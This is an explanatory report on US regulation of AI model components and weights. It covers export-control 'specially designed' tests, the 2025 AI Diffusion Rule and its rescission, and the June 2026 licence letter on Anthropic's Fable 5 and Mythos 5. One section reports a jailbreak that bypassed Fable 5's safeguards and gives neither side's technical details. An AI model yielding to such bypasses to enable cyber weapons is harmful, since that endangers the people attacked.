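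The definition works in two steps, which exporters call catch and release. The first step catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance described in a control entry. It also catches a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a listed item.

The second way is very broad, since it would catch every screw in a military aircraft. The second step therefore releases a part if it meets any one of six conditions:

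- the government has already classified it, in a formal determination, as something outside the "specially designed" controls
- it is a fastener, washer, spring, wire or similar item, whatever its shape
- it matches a part used in an unlisted or lightly controlled product that is or was in production
- its developer knew it would go into both listed products and unlisted or lightly controlled ones
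- its developer made it for general use, with no particular product in mind
- its developer made it for unlisted products, or for a mix of unlisted and lightly controlled ones

The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates the process with a gasket for a tractor in entry 9A990, which it controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lightest control it uses. The first step catches the gasket because it is a part for use in a listed product. Gaskets are not among the named fasteners and washers, but the third condition releases this one if manufacturers also fit it to a pick-up truck that is in production and has no entry of its own. If only the tractor uses the gasket, that condition fails. The maker could still rely on the fourth condition by showing that it developed the gasket for both vehicles, even if the truck never went into production.

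To use any of the last three conditions, the maker needs documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. Without them the part stays controlled, even if the maker's account is true. Exporters normally classify their own goods and can ask BIS to confirm the result. BIS does not need to show in advance that a part is dangerous, and the exporter has to identify a condition that releases it.

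The "peculiarly responsible" test is narrower. BIS illustrates it with entry 1A007, which covers equipment specially designed to set off explosives electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal that could trigger a charge, but its range is short and its coding is simpler than detonation equipment usually requires, so it is not specially designed. A device with a longer range, stronger coding and signals specific to blasting caps would be specially designed.

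Software can use the releases, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has adapted them for it. The "form" of a program means its design, logic flow and algorithms, and its "fit" means its ability to connect with another item. The list of items that can be released does not include technology, and BIS classified model weights as technology in 2025. Under BIS guidance, the "peculiarly responsible" test is the whole definition for items outside the list, such as finished products and materials. If BIS wrote an entry for "specially designed" adapters and classified them as technology, that test would probably apply without any of the six releases. If it classified them as software, their makers could try the releases, though an adapter built for one controlled model would meet few of them.

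### Laboratory tests and the limits of a component clause

The broadest component clause of the four is in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It defines a medical device as an instrument, apparatus, machine, in vitro reagent "or other similar or related article, including any component, part, or accessory" intended for diagnosing or treating disease, among other uses. The part need not be important or specially designed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) administers the definition, and the main test is what the maker intends the product to do.

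FDA moderates this by regulation. A company that makes raw materials or components for someone else's device generally does not have to register with the agency, and the company that assembles the finished device is responsible for what goes into it. In 2016, Congress also removed listed software functions, such as administrative programs for hospitals, from the definition of a device. It would not have needed to do so if software could never be a device.

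In May 2024 FDA issued a rule on laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs. A hospital may, for example, develop its own test for a rare mutation because nobody sells a kit for it. FDA had long maintained that these tests were devices but had mostly not enforced the device requirements against them. The rule would phase out that leniency over four years. FDA reasoned that a laboratory combining reagents, instruments and software into a test system was manufacturing a device, just as a kit company does.

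Judge Sean Jordan, of the federal trial court for eastern Texas, vacated the rule on March 31, 2025, five days after the Supreme Court decided *VanDerStok*. He held that the statute's words describe physical products, while a laboratory-developed test is a professional service in which trained staff use products to get a result. He also relied on a 1988 law under which a different federal agency regulates laboratories. Congress had written that law specifically for laboratory testing, which made it harder to believe that the device law already covered the same work. FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the regulation's old text.

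The component clause did not give FDA the authority to issue the rule. The reagents and instruments were devices before the ruling and still are, but FDA could not use its authority over them to regulate the service that uses them. In the same way, a scalpel is a device, but the operation a surgeon performs with it is not. A wrong result poses the same risk to a patient whether the laboratory bought the test or built it, which is a reason to regulate the tests, but the judge objected that Congress had not given FDA that job. A company that keeps its AI model on its own servers and sells answers could similarly argue that it provides a service, though the outcome would depend on the statute.

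### What silence on components means

| Regime | Who decides | Test for a part | Way out for ordinary parts | What the agency must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exports | NRC, after consulting three departments | Especially designed or prepared for a nuclear facility | General licence, or transfer to Commerce | The part matters for nuclear explosives |
| Drug precursors | DEA | Principal compound, one step from the drug | No scheduling of earlier precursors on that ground alone | Control is necessary to limit manufacture |
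| Export control | Exporter first, BIS on request | Responsible for listed performance, or for use in a listed product | Six releases | Little in advance; the exporter must document some releases |
| Medical devices | FDA | Component of an article intended for medical use | Component makers generally need not register | The product is an article with a medical purpose |

Congress has also written component clauses for less dangerous products. *Purposes and coverage*, a section of the energy-efficiency law in the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary of Energy treat parts of consumer products as industrial equipment. The Secretary must first find that companies sell the parts to a significant extent for other purposes and that the parts meet the law's general requirements for such equipment.

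When an agency claims power over components under a statute that does not mention them, its opponents can cite these clauses as evidence that Congress knows how to grant that power. This argument has some force, but it is weaker than Justice Thomas's argument about the gun law, which compared neighbouring parts of a single definition and still did not persuade the majority in *VanDerStok*. Courts have less reason to read meaning into a difference in wording when different Congresses wrote the statutes decades apart on different subjects.

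That decision was about unfinished versions of the regulated item, such as a frame with its plastic tabs still attached. A component is different because it can be complete and still be only part of the regulated item, as a pump is part of a reactor. Under a statute that licensed "AI models" and did not mention parts, an agency could therefore argue that a late checkpoint or a base model is already a model. It would have a much harder time arguing this about an adapter or a single file of weights, which nobody would ordinarily call a model. To reach those, it would need a component clause or a general power over "items" like the one in ECRA.

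When a statute does not mention components, the agency also lacks the limits that Congress wrote into the express powers. DEA's power stops at the immediate precursor, and the NRC's covers only parts that matter for nuclear explosives. An agency that infers a power over components has to set its own limit and defend it in court, where ATF's open-ended factors have already run into trouble.

Legislators could set the limits themselves. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses aircraft certification, drug approval and reactor licensing as templates for approving AI systems, and aircraft certification covers the design of "all component parts". The scope of an AI law would depend on which of the clauses above it copied. A law copied from section 811(e) might cover the base model from which a developer trains a dangerous assistant, but not the data used to train the base model. One copied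 from the device definition would cover almost everything, including the code that loads the weights.

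## What did the 2025 US export rule on model weights cover, and how did it end?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first American licence requirement for model weights in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with chips. It required a licence, with exceptions, to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and it capped the computing power that most countries could import. It also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers have not published the weights. The rule took effect on January 13, but exporters had until May 15 to comply. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed the entry in November 2026.

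### Why BIS singled out weights

BIS reasoned that the weights are the one part of a model that a rival can't easily find or recreate. Developers often publish their architectures, and outsiders can work out many of the unpublished ones. Training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips, which the same rule restricted. Someone who obtains trained weights needs far fewer chips and can more easily remove the model's safeguards.

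BIS also worried that a leak could not be reversed, because anyone with an ordinary computer can copy weights and send them to others. It gave the example of a terrorist organization that obtains the weights once and keeps the model's full capabilities permanently.

BIS decided which models were advanced enough by counting the calculations used to train them. For a given architecture, more computation generally produces a better model, and developers set a computing budget before training, so they would know early whether the rule applied. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Controlling smaller models would have achieved little because companies already stored their weights all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected models trained with 10^26 or more operations to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

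The computation count is only a proxy for what a model can do. BIS acknowledged that proprietary methods let some developers get more capability from the same computation, and a developer with good enough methods could build a dangerous model below the threshold. The agency said it would consider better measures as they became available.

### How the entry defined the controlled item

Entry 4E091 covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. A technical note defined a parameter as "any value learned during training", which includes weights and biases (constants that the network adds to its weighted sums). The rule counted operations from the main training run and everything after it, such as fine-tuning, but not from data collection and preparation.

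The note also gave a method for counting operations. In a single layer with N weights, processing one training example takes 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes another 4N, so training on D examples takes 6ND operations. By this formula, training a model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion words or word fragments, using all the weights on each one, would take 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just enough to be covered by the entry. A model with 32 billion weights, the size of the larger Olmo 3, would need about 520 trillion fragments to reach the entry's threshold.

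BIS anticipated that developers might use distillation to stay below the threshold. Under another note, if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it. For example, if a company spent 2 × 10^25 operations training a small model, mostly on unpublished answers from a closed model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, the small model would count as having taken at least 3.2 × 10^26 operations. It would need a licence even though its own training was well below the threshold. If several closed models had supplied the data, the developer added the training operations of only the largest.

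### The exclusions for open models

The entry did not cover published weights, which the general exclusion for published technology already exempted. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Tracking large-scale AI models*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI, found that most open models had been trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 operations, at least a hundred times fewer. BIS also concluded that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being, because small firms and independent safety researchers depended on these weights. It cited a July 2024 report by NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy. The report had found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

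An open model that a developer trained further stayed excluded if the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a reference number, whichever was higher. The reference number appears to be the amount of computation needed to match the best open model. If that was 4 × 10^26 operations, a company could add 10^26 operations to an open model without bringing it under export control. BIS gave the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25 in its explanation of the rule, but the entry's figure of 2.5 × 10^25 is probably the intended one, since it is a quarter of 10^26.

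BIS also used the same reference number to exclude some closed models from the control. It described the exclusion as covering closed models less powerful than the best open one, since nobody would bother to steal them. Instead of comparing performance directly, the entry set a cutoff at the number of operations a developer would need, with the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations did not need a licence. A closed model weaker than the best open one could therefore still need a licence if its developer had wasted computation, and efficient training could exempt a stronger one.

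Exporters could classify their own models using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if available, or they could ask BIS for a classification. The compute threshold for control could rise as open models improved, but BIS specified that it should not fall when training methods became more efficient, so that a model released from control would not come back under it.

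This made the scope of the American licence depend partly on what other developers published, including those in China. One strong open release could free a group of American closed models from the licence requirement. A developer that wanted to sell its weights privately to one bank in India needed a licence, which BIS would probably refuse, but it could post the same file online for everyone, including the bank, without one. BIS's reasoning about small firms and researchers supports letting developers publish, but it does not explain why a private sale would be more dangerous than a public release of the same weights.

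### Checkpoints, adapters and subsets of weights

The entry mentioned checkpoints only in the note on generated data, which treated "different checkpoints or fine-tuned variants" of the generating model as one model. It did not list them among the things it controlled, so whether it covered a checkpoint depended on the definitions of parameters and operations.

A checkpoint contains values learned during training, so the entry would have covered it once training had passed 10^26 operations, even if the developer planned to continue for weeks. The entry would also have covered a base model if its main training run alone had reached the threshold. This threshold is much clearer than ATF's eight factors for unfinished guns, since nobody has to judge how easily a buyer could finish the item. But a checkpoint at 9.9 × 10^25 operations would not have been covered, although it might perform almost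 as well as one saved a day later.

The rule restricted partial training at approved data centres abroad, called validated end users, which could receive chips in large quantities. Without authorization, these data centres could not train a controlled model "in whole or in part" outside a short list of countries, or do so as a cloud service for companies based outside those countries. A developer therefore could not have run the first half of the training at such a site and exported an early checkpoint to finish at home. The site could fine-tune an existing controlled model if this took no more than 25% of the original training operations.

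The rule was less clear about subsets of weights. Read literally, "any value learned during training" covers a single file or even a single number, because the entry set no minimum amount. But the note also equated parameters with model weights, and all of BIS's reasons concerned working models. An exporter could have argued that the agency did not mean to cover one file that was useless on its own. BIS could have reasonably replied that this reading would let a developer send the files one at a time. An aggregation rule, like the NRC's provision against exporting a reactor in pieces, would have settled the matter, but BIS did not write one.

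Whether the rule covered an adapter depends on whether the adapter's values are parameters "for" the large model it modifies. The entry counted fine-tuning together with the main training run, which suggests that BIS would have treated the adapter and the original as one trained model. On that reading, an adapter for a closed model above the threshold would have needed a licence, while one for an open model would not, provided its training stayed within the limit for extra operations. BIS stopped enforcement before exporters had to comply, so these readings remain untested.

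### Which transfers needed a licence

Exporters needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, or to transfer them between parties within a foreign country. BIS would apply a presumption of denial when the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in these 19 places could use an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which let them hold the weights without a licence in most countries, but not in Macau or a group of countries that includes China.

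To use that exception, a company had to keep the weights in a secure facility. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the rule in an archive of AI policy documents, sets out the conditions:

- The site had to meet a strict federal cybersecurity standard, with an outside assessor confirming this every year.
- The server areas could have no windows, and the site needed either a roving guard at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a response within 15 minutes.
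- The weights had to sit on devices that no other organization used.
- The operator had to screen staff with unescorted access against sanctions lists and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or the other countries in its group.

The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the whole model within six months, the connection could offer only a narrow, reviewed interface, such as one for asking the model questions. A model with 1 trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, so this requirement would apply above about 127 kilobytes per second, which is slower than many home internet connections upload. Operators had until January 15, 2026 to meet the conditions.

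BIS placed no new restrictions on customers who use a model through a chat window or another online service, because the rule was about where the weights were stored. It also exempted permanent employees of companies based in the listed places from the deemed-export requirement. The French engineer in California could therefore open the file without a licence, and so could a Chinese colleague on the permanent staff.

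The rule also covered weights trained abroad if the developer used chips or servers subject to American export rules. BIS treated the chips as a major component of the "plant" that produced the weights. It argued that nobody could train at this scale without advanced chips and that many foreign developers used ones made with American technology. If a French company trained a large enough model in France on such chips, the weights would have been subject to the EAR, though the company would often have qualified for the exception. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on uncontrolled hardware would not have removed the weights from the EAR.

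The rule created a new "red flag", BIS's term for a warning sign that an exporter should investigate. It applied to cloud companies that rented out computing power to help train a controlled model for a customer based outside the listed places. BIS presumed a substantial risk that the customer would export the weights without permission. The provider was supposed to ask about the customer's plans and, if the customer intended to export, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. Otherwise, the provider might have aided a violation. BIS was concerned that a foreign company's American subsidiary could receive the weights from a cloud provider inside the United States and then send them to its parent company abroad. Renting out the computers did not itself require a licence under this provision.

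### One model worked through the entry

The AI company xAI released Grok 3 on February 17, 2025, between the rule's effective date and its compliance date. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of estimates for large AI models, lists Grok 3's training compute as about 4.64 × 10^26 operations. The estimate is based on the size of xAI's computing cluster and the length of the training run, whereas xAI would have used its own records.

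By that figure, training Grok 3 took more than four times the threshold. xAI had not published the weights at release, so the exclusion for published models did not apply. The exclusion for weaker closed models would have applied only if matching the best open model took more than 4.64 × 10^26 operations. That was very unlikely, since BIS knew of no open model above 10^26. xAI would therefore have classified the weights under 4E091. The table shows what the rule would then have required.

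| What xAI does with the weights | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| Moves them to its own secure data centre in Britain or India | No licence, under the exception |
| Sells a copy to a company based in India | Licence needed, and BIS presumes refusal |
| Sends a copy to a company in China | Licence needed, and BIS presumes refusal |
| Lets a permanent employee in California from any country open the file | No licence |
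| Answers questions from customers in India through a website | No licence |
| Publishes them for anyone to download | No licence, and the control ends |

Training would have passed 10^26 operations about 22% of the way through the run, so the entry did not cover checkpoints from the first fifth. xAI could have sent one to a partner in India without a licence. If the partner had then continued training it on American chips until the total passed the threshold, the entry would have covered the resulting weights as a foreign-made item, and the partner would have needed permission to pass them on.

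### Who objected

Most of the opposition was to the chip limits. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness, and the European Commission complained that it restricted sales to some EU member states. The 18 favoured partners included only 10 of the EU's 27 members, which left out NATO allies such as Poland and Portugal. The public docket for the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) rule recorded 67 comments.

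The new administration's Commerce Department also criticized the rule. It called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said the rule would have severely harmed industry and US interests, according to GAO's legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The department condemned the framework as a whole and did not single out the control on weights.

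### From non-enforcement to rescission

On May 13, 2025, Commerce announced that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had told BIS officials not to enforce the rule. An agency normally has to issue another rule to repeal a rule, and BIS had only promised to do that later, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains. Many accounts, including Akin's law firm summary *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, still treat the announcement as the end of the rule. Commerce's wording added to the confusion, because the web version of its press release announced a rescission while the PDF version described one that the department had "initiated".

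The rule meanwhile stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, and the licence exception in eCFR, the government's online edition, still referred to 4E091. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), BIS sent the White House budget office a final rule under the same rulemaking in February 2026. The government's regulatory agenda had described a plan to rescind only "portions" of the 2025 changes. In May 2026, the 2025 rule was still in force.

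Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement was subject to the Congressional Review Act. Under that law, a new rule cannot take effect until the agency sends it to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO, and Congress can then vote to strike it down. The law uses the Administrative Procedure Act's broad definition of a rule, with three exceptions, so a press release can qualify.

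On May 12, 2026, GAO agreed with Commerce that the planned rescission was not yet a final action it could review. Non-enforcement was final, however, because the department had already decided on it and applied it to every exporter from then on. Commerce argued that it was only informing the public how it would use its discretion, and cited an earlier GAO decision that had found a Justice Department memo about prosecuting illegal border crossings exempt. GAO replied that the memo had left the underlying legal duties unchanged and only shifted resources, whereas Commerce had suspended licensing and reporting duties for an entire industry and had itself said that this would have a "significant positive impact" on the market. GAO concluded that blanket non-enforcement was itself a rule, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

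The decision did not require BIS to enforce the rule, but it left exporters in an uncertain legal position. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that month that the rule was legally in effect, that BIS had not submitted its announcement to Congress, and that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. A company that had sent controlled weights abroad without a licence could argue that it had relied on the press release, but it had no formal exemption. Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

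BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule through an interim final rule effective on November 19, 2026, according to another law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule removed entry 4E091 along with the provision on weights trained abroad, the Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception and the programme for validated data centres, but it was mainly about Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. BIS's press release for it, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions neither the rescission nor model weights. The licence requirement for weights had therefore remained formally in force for 18 months after the compliance date, though BIS did not enforce it.

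Holland & Knight mentions no replacement for 4E091, and no entry on the Commerce Control List now appears to cover model weights by name. Unpublished weights of American origin are still subject to the EAR, but unless another entry describes them, they are now EAR99 items and usually need no licence. The EAR no longer contains the provision that specifically extended it to weights a foreign company trains abroad on American chips. BIS can still require a licence for particular models by letter, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, while 4E091 was still in the regulations.

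## What happened when the US required a licence for two named models?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person. The department used an is-informed letter rather than the dormant entry 4E091. Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Commerce eased the requirement two weeks later and withdrew it on June 30.

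### The two models

Anthropic had announced its first Mythos model in April and kept it from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Selected companies used it to look for flaws in critical programs. On June 9, Anthropic released two successors that run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 was for a restricted group of customers, with some of those safeguards lifted.

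A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers voluntarily show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Agencies had until August to set up the formal process, but a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before the launch and received its approval (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had sued.

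### What the letter of June 12 required

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. Commerce did not publish it, but Bloomberg and Reuters obtained copies, and Bloomberg printed the text on June 16. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before any export of the models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, quotes the full sentence.

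The requirement covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. It applied to every destination, including close allies. Foreign persons include organisations incorporated abroad as well as individuals.

Lutnick identified the controlled items as "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", according to Harvard Law Review. BIS had singled out model weights in 2025, but Lutnick did not. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

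Because the US named two products, it was obvious which finished models needed a licence, but not which of their parts did. A full copy of the weights would surely have counted as a copy of the model. It is less clear whether the base model, an earlier checkpoint or an adapter trained for Fable 5 would have counted too, since a product name does not describe the stages that led to the product. This would have mattered most to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom presumably work with those files, which customers never handle.

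The letter also covered online customers and permanent employees of American companies, two groups that the 2025 rule did not cover. Applying it to online customers depends on treating access to a model as an export, which is legally disputed.

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that the models could reach such users, but he did not explain what those users would do with them. It is also unclear how a risk in those countries justified requiring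 a licence for a Canadian programmer, and lawyers doubt that the cited provisions cover such a requirement.

According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic had to apply through the ordinary online portal of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it by letter. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach. Under its published procedures, BIS reviews a licence application by considering the item, its end use and the reliability of each party to the transaction. It can do this for a shipment of chips to one buyer, but it could not do it for each customer of a service that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

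### The shutdown

That evening, Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models. Willison (2026), a software developer, had a script sending Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The script got a reply just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern and an error message at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

The letter's terms left Americans free to use the models, but the government seems to have wanted a complete shutdown. Amodei told Lutnick by telephone that evening that the requirement meant the company could not offer the model, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." The Wall Street Journal reported the exchange, citing people familiar with the call, and thezvi quotes the passage in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. If the account is accurate, the rule about foreigners was meant to take the models off the market.

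The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The British prime minister reportedly asked for an exemption for British people and companies, and the US refused. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and public bodies in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. They conclude that any country without its own leading developer now has to plan for losing access within days.

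Inside Anthropic, the letter applied to any employee who was not a US citizen or permanent resident. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controlling the weights in this way could bar some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

### Two accounts of the flaw

The government made its case mostly through David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, on Fable 5. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. By Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and sent the letter reluctantly, as a last resort, after the company refused.

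In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence from the government and that the letter contained no details of the security concern. Its staff had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. It added that the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent narrower jailbreaks, and argued that if the government recalled every model with one, no leading developer could release anything new.

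Anthropic and the government agreed that someone had bypassed a safeguard, but disagreed about how much danger this showed. Anthropic judged the bypass by what the demonstration had produced. The government's alarm is easier to understand as a worry about what else the same method might reach, because Fable 5's filters restrict access to the same underlying model that Mythos 5 uses. One demonstration with minor results cannot rule out more serious ones. But the government did not publish any test showing that the bypass went further. It also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a concern about the abilities themselves.

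On June 14, over 80 cybersecurity professionals, some in senior posts at companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, publicly asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to Dawn. Some observers suspected retaliation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by presenting the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. His claim does not establish why Commerce acted, but it shows why a company in Anthropic's position would want the reasons in writing.

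### How Commerce eased and then withdrew the requirement

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, joined a meeting at Commerce on June 15. Three days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and asked for answers by June 26. They asked what evidence Commerce had of a military-intelligence risk, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817. They also asked what criteria it would use to lift the requirement and who would decide.

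On that day, Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that safeguards were now good enough for certain trusted partners, listed in an annex, to have Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

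The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order makes more sense if Commerce was relying on who the users were than if the fault was in Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce could approve a list of organisations for Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone.

The third letter, of June 30, withdrew the requirement for both models. The table shows who needed Commerce's permission at each stage.

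| Who would receive the model | From June 12 | From June 26 | From June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens and permanent residents in the United States | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Licence for both models | Licence for Fable 5 only | No licence |
| Foreign employees of the listed partners | Licence for both models | Licence for Fable 5 only | No licence |
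| Other foreign persons, anywhere | Licence for both models | Licence for both models | No licence |

Lutnick based the withdrawal of the licence requirement on BIS's new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, and on commitments from Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reinstate the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) describes the same terms.

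The main technical change was new classifiers, programs that detect and block forbidden requests. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with these classifiers, which blocked more cybersecurity tasks than before and, for a time, sent some routine coding requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government access to models before release, information about jailbreaks and misuse, and resources for joint research. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear which of these changes had persuaded officials.

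Commerce therefore restored access through negotiation, lifting the requirement instead of granting licences. The commitments work much like licence conditions, since the company has continuing duties and Commerce can punish a breach by reimposing the requirement. They also cover future models, which the June 12 letter did not name.

### The Legion lawsuit

A customer, rather than Anthropic, challenged the letter in court. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company, used Fable 5 to develop its drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23, it sued in the federal court in Washington, D.C., naming Lutnick among the defendants. It asked the court to set the directive aside and said it would seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*.

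Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and that the model and its answers were informational materials, which federal law partly shields from trade restrictions. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because competitors would gain ground that it could not recover, as quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*. The duty to seek a licence fell on Anthropic, and the letter gave customers nothing to apply for. The June 26 exemptions did not help Legion because they did not cover Fable 5.

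Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the requirement, Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The case ended without a ruling on whether the letter was lawful. Anthropic, the company with the most direct grievance, was not a party. It had called the letter disproportionate, but while the talks continued it said it was grateful to the administration. Its two lawsuits over the Pentagon's blacklisting are separate from this case and have produced conflicting rulings. A California judge temporarily blocked the designation, while an appeals court in Washington declined to block it.

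### What the head of BIS told Congress

In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter. Imposing a licence requirement by letter therefore takes fewer agencies than deciding a licence application.

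Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is responsible for this kind of assessment. He did not say what the centre had found about Fable 5.

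Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of advanced models and pointed to the executive order's voluntary arrangement in the meantime. Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, and Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. The arrangement is voluntary only in form, because the government backs it with the threat of such limits.

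### Licensing by letter

Commerce had sent is-informed letters before, mostly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, and these typically required a licence for sales to particular Chinese customers. The department keeps the letters private and often follows them with a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains this practice and concludes that the method was familiar but the breadth of the Anthropic letter was unprecedented. Under an ordinary letter, a company has to stop selling a certain chip to a certain buyer but can go on selling to everyone else. Anthropic could not do this because it could not tell which of its users the letter covered.

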